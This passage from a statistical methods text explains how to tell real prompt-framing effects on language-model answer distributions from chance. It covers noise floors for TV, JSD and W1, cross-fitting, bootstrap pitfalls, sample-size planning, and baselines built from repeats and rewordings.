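Under framing A, a rating of 3 has a probability of 0.4. A sample of 100 answers contains 40 of them on average, give or take about 5, and the counts in two such samples typically differ by about 7. The difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero over many repetitions. But TV uses the absolute value of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

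To find the average, take a single answer with probability p. Its share in n draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the difference between two independent shares has twice that. If the difference is roughly normally distributed, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. This comes to 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)). Adding this up over the answers and halving the sum, as TV does, gives

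expected TV ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

For framing A, chance alone produces a total variation distance (TV) of about 1.07/√n, where n is the number of answers per framing. That is 0.24 with 20 answers, 0.11 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. With 20 answers, a true TV of 0.20 is smaller than the distance chance produces.

W1 adds up gaps between cumulative shares, so the same reasoning applies with F(k), the share of ratings at or below k, in place of p:

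expected W1 ≈ 2 Σ √(F(k)(1 − F(k)) / (πn))

There is no halving here. *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces* (Sommerfeld and Munk, 2016) derives the large-sample distribution of W1 when the answers don't shift between conditions, and this average follows from it. In the paper's simulations, this distribution was a good approximation even for small samples.

The JSD floor follows from the G statistic. With n answers per framing, G equals 4n times the JSD in nats, and with K possible answers it averages K − 1 when nothing has changed. Hence

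expected JSD ≈ (K − 1) / (4n) nats

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the same result directly from the definition of the JSD. They want to monitor credit-risk models by checking whether a bank's borrowers this year still resemble last year's.

These are averages, and values produced by chance exceed them in close to half of all comparisons, so a detection threshold has to be higher. The usual choice is the 95th percentile, which chance values exceed only 5 percent of the time. The table lists the average and the 95th percentile for framing A, both calculated with large-sample approximations that are rough at 20 answers.

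| Answers per framing | 20 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV, average | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| TV, 95th percentile | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| JSD in bits, average | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| JSD in bits, 95th percentile | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| W1 in steps, average | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| W1 in steps, 95th percentile | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With 100 answers per framing, the TV of 0.20 and the JSD of 0.049 bits between A and B are above their thresholds, but the W1 of 0.20 steps is below its threshold. It is barely above the average that chance produces, because W1 adds up chance differences at every boundary on the scale, while the shift from A to B crosses only one. Between A and C, W1 is 0.40 steps, which is above its threshold.

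Quadrupling the number of answers halves the chance floors for TV and W1 and divides the JSD floor by four. This doesn't make the JSD more sensitive, because for small shifts of the same shape it grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift also divides the JSD by four.

When the two samples differ in size, 1/n in these formulas becomes the average of 1/n and 1/m. With 900 answers under A and 100 under B, the difference expected from chance alone is the same as with 180 under each. A researcher who can collect 1,000 answers in total should therefore usually split them evenly.

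### More possible answers, more noise

The TV floor depends on the answer distribution. A model that always answers 3 has a floor of zero because its answers never vary. For K possible answers, the floor is highest when they are all equally likely, and it then equals √((K − 1)/(πn)). This follows from a result in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) on the distance between one sample and the distribution it came from.

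With 100 answers per framing and equally likely options, the average floors are:

| Possible answers | TV | JSD (bits) | W1 (steps) | W1 as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 11 | 0.178 | 0.036 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

Replacing a five-point scale with an eleven-point one raises the TV that chance alone produces by more than half and multiplies the JSD by 2.5. W1 as a share of the scale hardly changes, because a chance move to a neighbouring rating covers less of the scale when the steps are finer. This is a practical reason to use W1 on long rating scales, besides the fact that it accounts for their order.

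The same effect raises TV when free text is split into more categories, even if the framing doesn't change the answers. This is partly because many rare categories turn up in one sample and not the other. In *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) use "missing mass" for the total probability of the answers absent from a sample, and note that it makes two distributions look further apart than they are. They study a family of divergences that includes the JSD, and show that smoothing helps when there are many categories.

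One of their smoothing methods adds half an answer to every category before computing shares. For two samples of n answers each, spread over K categories, this multiplies TV by n/(n + K/2). With 300 categories and 100 answers per sample, the factor is 0.4. With five ratings and 100 answers it is 0.98, so this smoothing barely changes TV for a typical self-report question.

No other estimator helps much either. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, show that plugging the observed shares into the formula, the ordinary method, gives a worst-case error on the order of √(K/n). Their best possible estimator does about as well with n answers as the ordinary one does with n ln n. This helps when K is in the thousands, but the procedure is complicated, and the guarantee leaves out constants that matter in small problems.

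*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that reading the option probabilities directly avoids the floor. Researchers who can't do this have to deal with the floor another way.

### Measuring the floor instead of calculating it

The formulas assume independent draws and a known answer distribution. A more direct approach is to ask the same thing twice. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) runs 200 test prompts a second time with a different random seed and averages the absolute difference between the paired results. It measures this noise floor separately for each model and prompting style, which seems right, since a floor measured on a model that varies its answers a lot would be far too high for one that rarely does.

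Chance variation can also be estimated with less work by splitting existing data. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, did this to check whether 86 counselling conversations written by experts and role-players resemble 124 real ones that have to stay private. They split the real conversations into random halves 1,000 times and computed the JSD between the halves. For the counsellors' strategies, the average was 0.0016 bits, while the JSD between the artificial and real conversations was 0.0035. That is more than twice the average, but 4 percent of the random splits gave a value at least that large, so the difference is only just detectable when the 95th percentile is the threshold.

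Split halves overstate the floor because each half is smaller, and so noisier, than the samples in the real comparison. Splitting 100 answers under framing A gives two groups of 50 and an average TV of about 0.15, but the right floor for comparing 100 with 100 is 0.11. The floor is too high by a factor of √2 for TV and W1, and 2 for the JSD. In the counselling study the halves had 62 conversations each, which by the same reasoning overstates the JSD floor by a factor of about 1.6. Steigerwald and colleagues add a version matched for size in an appendix.

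Additional self-reports are usually easy to collect, so the simplest approach is to draw 200 answers under the baseline framing and 100 under the new one. Splitting the baseline answers into two batches of 100 and measuring the distance between them gives an estimate of the difference due to chance at that sample size. Comparing the batches can also reveal problems that a formula would miss, such as a provider changing the model between two days of data collection. One split gives only one distance, so estimating a percentile requires reshuffling the 200 answers into new batches many times.

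### Subtracting the floor

Subtracting the average floor from a measured distance is correct only if chance inflates the distance by as much when there is a real shift as when there is none. TV doesn't meet this condition, so reducing the TV of 0.20 between A and B to 0.09 in this way would not correctly estimate the real shift.

If the shares in the example are the true probabilities, the true TV is 0.20. Rating 2 rises by 20 points. Chance might make that 14 or 26 but will almost never reverse it, so errors in the two directions cancel on average. Chance inflates TV only through ratings 1, 4 and 5, whose probabilities are the same under both framings. With 100 answers per framing, the measured TV averages 0.26. Subtracting the full floor of 0.11 leaves 0.15, which is about as far below the true TV as the measured value was above it.

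Šekrst's comparison of the plain "Are you conscious?" with the one-word version is similar. With 25 answers to each version, chance alone would produce an average TV of about 0.11 if there were no real change. The measured TV of 0.32 is probably inflated by much less than that, because nearly all of it comes from two answers whose shares clearly changed.

Subtracting the floor, the average value that chance alone produces, works better for the JSD than for TV. For A and B with 100 answers per framing, the JSD averages about 0.064 bits when the true value is 0.049. Subtracting the floor of 0.014 gives 0.050. This works because the JSD's bias hardly depends on whether there is a shift. The JSD curves smoothly through the point where two probabilities are equal, while TV is built from absolute values, which have a sharp corner there. An analyst who wants to estimate the size of a shift, rather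 than test for one, may be better off correcting the JSD.

The bootstrap can also estimate the bias. It treats the observed answers as the true distribution and draws new samples from them with replacement. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes a bootstrap bias correction for the JSD, which is possible because the JSD, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is always finite.

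A second limitation of subtraction, for every measure, is that it moves the average to zero but leaves the spread unchanged. With 100 answers under an unchanged framing A, TV averages 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.04. After subtraction, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is still 0.04. Almost half of these comparisons give a positive score, and each would be a false alarm if a positive score were taken as evidence of a shift. Claiming a shift at the 5 percent level requires an adjusted TV above about 0.07, the gap between the 95th percentile and the average.

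### Cross-fitting

TV is inflated because the same data are used to determine both which answers gained probability and how much they gained. If chance adds three answers to rating 4 or removes three, TV counts a change of the same size either way. Cross-fitting uses one half of the data to find the direction of each change and the other half to measure its size.

The table shows one possible way to split the 100 answers under A and the 100 under B into halves of 50. It gives the count under B minus the count under A.

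| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −3 | +12 | −9 | −1 | +1 |
| Second half | +3 | +8 | −11 | +1 | −1 |

1. In the first half, ratings 2 and 5 gained answers and the others lost them.
2. In the second half, count a change as positive if it goes in the direction just learned and as negative if it doesn't. This gives −3 + 8 + 11 − 1 − 1 = 14. Dividing by 50 and halving, as for TV, gives 0.14.
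3. Swap the halves. The directions from the second half, applied to the first, give −3 + 12 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16, or 0.16.
4. The average, 0.15, is the cross-fitted estimate.

The ordinary TV is 0.26 in the first half and 0.24 in the second. Ratings 2 and 3 moved the same way in both halves, so their changes are added in full. Ratings 1, 4 and 5 changed direction, as noise often does, so their changes are subtracted. If the framing had no effect, the directions learned from one half would be unrelated to the changes in the other, and the estimate would average zero. Individual estimates can be negative, and the analyst should keep them negative because setting them to zero would reintroduce the bias.

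Splitting the data makes small real shifts come out too small, because a direction estimated from half the data is sometimes wrong. For A and B the underestimate is negligible with 100 answers per framing, where the estimate averages about 0.195, but with 20 answers per framing it averages only about 0.14. The result also depends on the split, so it makes sense to average over many random splits.

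### A simulation that compares the remedies

In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies on image generators, which pose the same statistical problem. When a fast model replaces a slower one, each picture of "a car" may look fine while the mix of colours changes. They generated 64 images per model for each of 192 prompts, had another model label each image's main colour as one of 11, and compared the colour distributions by TV.

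Simulations tested how far the result could be trusted, using samples of 64 from distributions with 11 categories, including uniform, long-tailed and two-peaked ones. In the table, a false alarm means a method indicated a shift when there was none. The first four methods indicated a shift when the 95 percent interval for total variation (TV) excluded zero.

| Method | Average TV under no change | False alarms | Average error when there is a shift |
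|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TV | 0.197 | 98% | +0.071 |
| Floor subtracted | 0.008 | 56% | −0.034 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.001 | 5% | −0.029 |
| Dirichlet shrinkage | 0.034 | 7% | +0.004 |
| Permutation test | | 5% | |

The 0.197 in the first row is consistent with the theoretical maximum of 0.22 for 11 equally likely answers and 64 draws. Subtracting a bootstrapped floor removes nearly all of the average bias but still raises a false alarm in more than half of the comparisons. It also overcorrects when there is a real shift, as in the contentment example. Dirichlet shrinkage, which pulls the observed shares towards a prior guess before comparing them, had the smallest error for real shifts but kept some bias when there was no shift.

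Subtracting the chance floor gave the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.996 between estimated and true order, although raw TV reached 0.991. If every comparison uses the same number of answers, the floor is nearly the same for all of them and barely affects the order. Yin and colleagues therefore use the subtracted score to rank models and cross-fitting to support claims about particular shifts. A self-report study that screens dozens of framings could do the same.

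The correction matters much more for claims about how large a shift is. Among the 14 pairs of models, the raw TV was 0.454 for the largest shift and 0.204 for the smallest, a ratio of about 2. About three quarters of the smaller value was noise, and subtracting the noise from both left 0.303 and 0.054, a ratio of nearly 6.

None of these methods protects against coding errors. In another simulation, Yin and colleagues mislabelled an extra 10 percent of the replacement model's images, which alone created an average shift of 0.064. Collecting more samples would not remove this false shift and would make it look more certain.

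The permutation test is the natural choice for checking whether anything changed. It has the right false-alarm rate, uses all the data at once and needs no formula for the noise floor. The average distance over the shuffles estimates the noise floor, and the 95th percentile of those distances is the detection threshold. Cross-fitting is more useful when the researcher also needs to know how large the shift is.

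### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near zero

Many studies put a bootstrap interval around a distance, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino illustrate one for TV. The method resamples each framing's answers separately, recomputes the distance each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. That range can be badly wrong when the true distance is at or near zero.

If the answer distribution for a yes-or-no question hasn't changed, the true TV is 0, but the two samples might still differ by, say, 6 percentage points, which gives a TV of 0.06. Sampling error in the real experiment could only push TV up from 0, while bootstrap resampling starts at 0.06 and can push it up or down, so the bootstrap reproduces the wrong kind of error. Sommerfeld and Munk trace the bootstrap's failure for W1 to the same kind of sharp corner at zero that the absolute value function has,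 which is their standard example. Their result holds for any distance between a finite set of answers, so it also covers TV, which equals W1 when every pair of different answers is 1 apart.

Resampling also adds noise to the noise already in the samples. For two samples of 100 from an unchanged framing A, TV averages 0.11, and the bootstrap values average about 0.15. Almost all the bootstrap values are above zero, so the interval almost never includes the true value, which is zero. This explains the 98 percent false alarm rate for raw TV. It probably also explains much of the 56 percent rate after subtraction, since subtracting 0.11 from values centred on 0.15 still leaves most of them positive.

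A large TV doesn't fully solve the bootstrap's problem. The TV between A and B is 0.20, but ratings 1, 4 and 5 each have the same probability in both, so TV still has a corner at each of them. The bootstrap works properly only if every answer's probability has clearly changed.

Sommerfeld and Munk's remedy is to resample far fewer answers than the original sample contains, perhaps 40 when there are 400 per framing, and rescale the results. The method is valid in large samples as long as the resampled number grows more slowly than the sample, but the analyst must choose that number, and different choices give different intervals. The permutation test avoids this problem when testing whether there is any shift. The ordinary bootstrap works for an interval around a single answer's change, such as the rise in rating 2, because a signed difference has no corner at zero.

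### How many answers are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real shift. For the chi-square test, it is calculated from the chi-square value that the true probabilities would give at the planned sample size. For A and B this value is 13.33 with 100 answers per framing, and it grows in proportion to the number of answers. With five possible answers and a threshold of 0.05, 80 percent power requires a value of about 11.9, so the study needs about 90 answers per framing.

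| Answers per framing | 20 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the shift from A to B | 21% | 51% | 80% | over 99% |

A test with twenty answers would miss this shift four times out of five. Detecting a shift half as large, with 10 percentage points moving from 3 to 2, takes about 350 answers, roughly four times as many as the full shift requires. Detecting a TV of 0.05 takes well over a thousand.

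Shifts with the same TV can need very different sample sizes. A rise in "yes" answers from 50 to 52 percent and a rise from 0 to 2 percent both have a TV of 0.02, but for 80 percent power the first needs about 9,800 answers per framing and the second needs about 400 with Fisher's exact test. The JSD is a better guide because the test statistic is roughly proportional to it. With five possible answers, the number needed per framing is about 4.3 divided by the JSD in bits. This gives 88 for A and B, close to the 90 from the full calculation, though the rule is less accurate when an answer is very rare.

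Testing more questions requires more answers to each, but the number of answers needed grows much more slowly than the number of questions. For the 41 questions in Anthropic's welfare interviews, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0012. Detecting the shift from A to B on a given question then takes about 170 answers per framing instead of 90.

Published power figures don't always apply to other comparisons. Yin and colleagues report that cross-fitting detects a true TV of 0.15 with 92 percent power from 64 samples and 31 percent power from 8. In the contentment example, with 64 answers per framing, the chi-square test would have only about 37 percent power to detect a shift of 15 percentage points from rating 3 to rating 2. The 92 percent figure may be higher because it averages over many prompts or because the shifts had a shape that is easier to detect.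 Simulating the planned comparison with made-up but plausible probabilities is safer and takes a few lines of code.

These numbers apply when both distributions are unknown. The task would be easier for someone who already knew both and only had to identify which framing had produced a batch of answers. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that ln(1/ε)/(0.693 × JSD) answers, with the JSD in bits, are always enough for an error rate of ε. For A and B and an error rate of 5 percent, the formula gives 88 answers. About 40 would be enough here, but the formula has to cover the worst case.

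Their second result is for a cruder method, in which the observer guesses the framing from each answer separately and takes a majority vote. The number of answers guaranteed to be enough then grows with 1/JSD² instead of 1/JSD, because each vote counts equally, however strongly the answer points to one framing. For A and B, the guarantee requires about 2,500 answers, but the vote actually needs only about 65. The bounds show how the requirement grows as the JSD shrinks, but they are much less useful for planning a particular study.

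### What the theory of closeness testing adds

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name closeness testing. Given samples from two unknown distributions over K possible answers, how many draws does it take to tell whether the distributions are identical or at least a certain distance apart? Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, settle the question up to a constant factor. The number needed, for a correct verdict at least two thirds of the time, is proportional to the larger of

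K^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and K^(1/2) / ε²

where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or twice the TV. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

For five ratings, the second expression is larger whenever TV is below about 0.33. Halving the shift then quadruples the number of answers needed, as in the contentment example. With hundreds of possible answers, such as the 300 airports in the study by Huang and colleagues, the first expression is larger at a TV of 0.20, and halving the shift multiplies the number of answers needed by only about 2.5.

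Detecting a shift takes fewer answers than describing it. Estimating a whole distribution to within ε takes a number of answers proportional to K/ε², while the number needed to detect a shift grows more slowly than K. When there are many categories, researchers can therefore establish that a framing changed the answers well before they can reliably identify which answers changed.

The test that Chan and colleagues use is close to an ordinary chi-square test. For equal samples with counts X and Y, it computes

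Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

This is the chi-square statistic minus one for each answer that occurs, because chance adds about one per answer. For A and B it is 13.33 − 5 = 8.33. The correction changes little with five ratings, but it matters when there are many rare answers, because then the number of different answers in the sample is random.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, build a test directly on the absolute differences that TV uses. They first warn that the expected sum of those differences is above zero even when nothing has changed, and that in some cases a real change makes it smaller. Framing A gives a simple example. Two single answers drawn under A differ 74 percent of the time, while an answer drawn under A differs from one drawn under a framing that always produces 3 only 60 percent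 of the time. With one answer per framing, the expected TV is therefore lower for this large shift than for no shift.

They draw two batches under each framing, add up the differences between framings, and subtract the differences between batches of the same framing. In the split used above for cross-fitting, the absolute differences between A and B add up to 26 in the first half and 24 in the second. The two halves of A could have the counts 12, 8, 21, 4, 5 and 8, 12, 19, 6, 5, which differ by a total of 12. The matching halves of B (9, 20, 12, 3, 6 and 11, 20, 8, 7, 4) also differ by 12. The statistic is 26 + 24 − 12 − 12 = 26. If the framing made no difference, all four batches would be interchangeable and the statistic would average exactly zero, at any sample size and for any answer distribution. This gives split-half baselines a sound theoretical basis, provided that all the batches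 are the same size.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also work out how many more answers a test needs to reach a lower error rate, δ. The simple way is to repeat the test and take the majority result, which multiplies the number of answers by something proportional to log(1/δ). The main terms in the number of answers their test needs grow only with the square root or cube root of log(1/δ), unless δ is extremely small. They mention the Bonferroni correction as a case where this matters, and the modest rise from 90 to 170 answers for 41 questions is an example of the same slow growth.

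In theory, equivalence tests need more answers than ordinary tests when there are many categories, because they have to separate small shifts from large ones instead of separating zero from large ones. For a fixed distance and K categories, Chan and colleagues put the number of answers needed at about K/log K, compared with K^(2/3) for the ordinary test. The difference is unimportant with five ratings but large with thousands of categories, so a researcher who hopes to show that a self-report is stable has good reason to decide on a few broad categories in advance.

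## Repeats or rewordings as the comparison

If a new framing shifts the answers by more than they vary between repeats of one prompt, the new prompt changed the answers. But a synonym or a typo might have changed them too. Some researchers therefore argue that a framing's effect is meaningful only if it is larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. Some published effects exceed the variation between repeats but are no larger than the effect of a harmless rewording.

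### Two baselines, two questions

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use repeated answers to the original prompt as the comparison. Their null hypothesis is that the original and altered prompts have the same answer distribution. They collect the same number of answers to each prompt and measure how similar in meaning the answers to the original prompt are to each other and to the answers to the altered prompt. They compare these two sets of similarities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), then run a permutation test. The test is valid because the answers are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every ordering of the pooled answers is equally probable.

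*Compared to What?* argues for using rewordings as the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to 919 medical questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and 14.1 percent when one sentence was paraphrased instead. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. The paper also revisits an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment decisions. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. This stricter comparison can still detect real effects, and it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

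The argument comes from causal inference. Changing the gender in a prompt means changing words, so each edit alters both the idea and the wording. Survey researchers use control edits for a similar reason. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) added typos to survey questions and scrambled letters within them, changes that don't noticeably affect people's answers. All nine models they tested had answers that shifted significantly under some of these edits.

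Comparison with repeats shows whether a particular prompt changed the answers, while comparison with rewordings helps show whether the idea behind the prompt did. A company that wants to know whether its new system prompt changes what a chatbot reports about itself only needs repeats, because its users will get exactly that prompt. A researcher might instead claim that telling a model it has no inner life makes it deny being conscious. That claim is about an idea rather than a particular wording, so comparing one sentence with repeats can't establish it.

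In the contentment example, the total variation (TV) between framings A and B is 0.20, just above 0.18, the value that would be exceeded by chance 5 percent of the time. So B's system prompt, which A lacks, probably changed the answers. The natural control is an irrelevant system prompt of about the same length. Suppose that 19 of these produce TVs from A of between 0.08 and 0.31. B's effect is then unremarkable, because irrelevant prompts produce shifts of similar size. To show at the 5 percent level that B does more than an irrelevant prompt, its TV would have to be larger than all 19, since a 20th irrelevant prompt would have the largest TV one time in 20.

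*Robust Is Salient* (2026) reports both comparisons for the same choices. Its models always pick their most probable option, so repeating a prompt gives the same choice and the repeat baseline is exactly zero. Against that baseline, the framings changed what the models chose. But inserting a neutral sentence in the same place also changed 14 to 37 percent of choices. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and framing, the framing's effect was indistinguishable from the neutral sentence's.

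### Direction, and what counts as harmless

Comparing only the size of changes can hide a real effect. Suppose ten harmless rewordings move the mean contentment rating by up to 0.3 steps, some up and some down, and a framing lowers it by 0.2 steps under all ten. The framing's effect is smaller than the largest rewording effect, but its consistent direction would be hard to explain by accidents of phrasing. *Compared to What?* therefore adds a regression that estimates the direction of an effect as well as its size.

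A rewording baseline also requires someone to judge whether the rewordings preserve the question's meaning, which is difficult for self-reports. Plisiecki and colleagues found that paraphrased questionnaire items about warmth and absorption measured the same trait only if they still described an experience. Versions that began "I process" did not. The models' answers suggest that "I feel" and "I process" are not interchangeable, though a researcher might treat them as such. Including rewordings like these raises the baseline and can make a real framing effect look like ordinary variation.

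The size of the edit matters too, because a framing that replaces three words should not have to shift the answers more than a paraphrase of the whole prompt does. *Compared to What?* recommends paraphrases that change about the same fraction of tokens as the edit under study.

A more direct way to test an idea is to word the framing itself in several ways. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses five framings, from prohibitive to permissive, each in three wordings. In a bargaining task, the slope across the five levels was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 for the three wordings, so the effect comes from the idea rather than from any one wording. By contrast, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 2.125 points between languages on an official questionnaire but by only −0.031 on a reworded one, although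 the overall pattern of differences between languages persisted.

Results often fall between these two. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 survey respondents from short profiles. They worded the formal version of the prompt in three ways. Compared with the casual version, the formal ones brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one in 14 of 18 cases. But after correction for multiple testing, the two alternative formal wordings differed from the original one in 6 of 12 comparisons of the Wasserstein distance (W1). The effect mostly kept the same direction across the formal wordings, but its size often changed.

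### How much wording matters

Rewording a question changes answers much more than repeating it in some tasks, and only slightly more in others. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress from images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares open-ended answers from 42 models and reports an average similarity of 0.821 among repeats and 0.781 across paraphrases, so rewording added little variation.

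The same set of outputs can vary more between prompts or more between repeats, depending on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explains 36 percent of the variance on one measure and repeats explain 11 percent. For fluency, the prompt explains 4 percent and repeats explain 34 percent.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of variation on ten questions about values, such as the importance of God in one's life. They asked 12 models each question ten times with one prompt, then once under each of 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. For 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs, the two standard deviations together exceeded the spread between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run with settings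 that allowed no randomness, gave the same answer in every repeat. A check based on repeats alone would have rated its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable as perfectly stable, but that answer differed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

These figures probably overstate the effect of harmless rewording. A "combative" tone arguably changes the framing, and Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that their program sometimes counted a rephrased or hedged reply as a different answer. Adding the two standard deviations also gives an upper limit on the combined noise.

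A model's answers about itself can change a lot when the same prompt is simply repeated. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks at three questionnaire items that 50 models received twice with identical prompts. The answers matched in only 70.5 percent of pairs. If a rewording changed 30 percent of such answers, ordinary sampling would account for the change.

Plisiecki and colleagues tested both repeats and rewordings for one statistic, which compares how much models disagree on an item when answering as themselves with how much they disagree when answering as a typical person. Values from a new round of data correlated with the original values at 0.54 for identical items, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items about the same trait. But scores averaged over 24 items correlated at 0.84 between questionnaires that shared no text. Averaging seems to cancel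 much of what is specific to each item, which is a good reason not to base a claim about self-reports on one question.

### Personality questionnaires under 625 equivalent prompts

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager and colleagues measured the effect of wording on questionnaires in unusual detail. They gave 13 open models two personality questionnaires with five-point scales, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. Each prompt told the model to answer as one of five invented people. The researchers then crossed these personas with five versions of each of four other components:

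- the wording of the persona's description
- the task instruction
- the wording of the questionnaire item
- the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5).

This makes 625 equivalent prompts for every persona and item. Schwager and colleagues read the option probabilities directly, so there was no sampling error and every difference came from the prompt.

On the Big Five Inventory, the average W1 between two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 steps for the most stable model to 1.05 for the least stable. The range for the Short Dark Triad was almost the same. In the contentment example, even the shift from framing A to C, at 0.40 steps, is smaller than the average for any of the 13 models. The comparison is a little unfair because two of the equivalent prompts usually differ in three or four components at once, while most researchers keep the instruction and the option symbols fixed. Those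 two components generally had larger effects than the wording of the persona or the item.

The largest Qwen model was more stable than the smallest, with an average distance of 0.58 steps compared with 1.05, but the average distance rose with size among the Gemma models. Some components barely affected the smallest Llama model because it failed to process them, so a small effect did not always indicate robustness.

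To compare the persona with the other components, Schwager and colleagues divided up the total variation in the answers. For N prompts, the total is

SS = (1/N) Σ d²

where d is the W1 between two prompts and the sum runs over all pairs. Doing the same calculation within groups of prompts that share, say, an instruction gives the variation that the instruction doesn't explain. The rest, as a fraction of the total, is the instruction's share. The artifact share is then the sum of the shares for the four irrelevant components, divided by the sum for all five.

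Even among the 14-billion-parameter models, the artifact share exceeded 50 percent for some Big Five items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median was between 80 and 100 percent for most models. Staying below 50 percent is demanding because the persona, the one relevant component, must matter more than four irrelevant ones combined. If all five mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80 percent. At 60 percent, the persona therefore still matters more than the average artifact, while above 80 percent, as on the Short Dark Triad, it matters less.

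A weak persona effect can also be appropriate. The descriptions include details like street photography and late-night coding, which are weak evidence of whether someone is manipulative, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may not be informative enough. Some rewordings are also questionable. In one set, a woman who "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews" becomes someone with financial struggles. Such rewordings can't explain the main result, though, because persona wording was among the components with the smallest effects.

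The study is also limited to small models with reasoning switched off, and larger models that reason before answering may be more stable. It never reverses the order of the options. Most models put 10 to 15 percent of their probability on tokens that weren't options, and two Ministral models put over 30 percent there. The analysis dropped this probability and rescaled the rest. The models also answered as invented people, so the study shows how sensitive questionnaire answers are to format but doesn't measure self-reports.

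### What a variance share depends on

Generalizability theory, an old method in psychology, divides variation among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on applying it to language models that rate text, where it estimates what share of the variation comes from prompts, models and repeated runs. Repeating a single prompt shows only the run-to-run variation.

The shares apply only to the set of conditions tested, however. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, July 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages, scored by an automatic sentiment classifier. The language of the question explained 26.5 percent of the variance in scores, and the brand only 1.5 percent. A corrected version in November showed that the language share drops to 5.1 percent when English is excluded. English answers made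 up an eighth of the total but received 591 of the 668 negative scores.

The English answers may really have been more negative, or the classifier may have treated them differently. Of the eight languages, only English was in the data used to tune the classifier for sentiment. Żatuchin also withdrew an analysis of how to divide queries between repeats and prompts. Its three repeated prompts were different tasks (describe the brand, list its strengths and weaknesses, say whether to recommend it), so they couldn't show how much harmless rewording matters. The remaining 69 percent of variance also included interactions between the other factors, so it wasn't purely repeat noise.

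A pilot study is therefore safer than a percentage borrowed from another study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot that varies every factor that might matter. In Messing's safety example, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance and the choice of model to judge the answers contributed 44 percent, so spending the budget on rewordings would have been a waste.

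### Answers that share a wording

A researcher might write ten wordings of a framing and collect ten answers to each. These 100 answers carry less information than 100 independent ones, because the answers to each wording form a cluster and tend to resemble each other.

The within-wording correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if every answer to a given wording is the same. With m answers per wording and n answers in total, the effective sample size is

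n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten wordings, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 2.8, so the 100 answers are worth about 36 independent ones. The average TV that chance alone produces under framing A then rises from 0.11 to about 0.18. A correlation of 0.2 means that wording has a substantial effect. If a rating of 3 has an average probability of 0.4, its probability under any one wording would typically be about 0.2 higher or lower. The correlation can also be far higher. The two standard deviations for robot scores imply a correlation of roughly 0.97, at which 100 answers to ten wordings are worth about ten independent ones.

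The table shows other ways to spend the queries, with the correlation still at 0.2.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth about | Average TV by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 | 0.18 |
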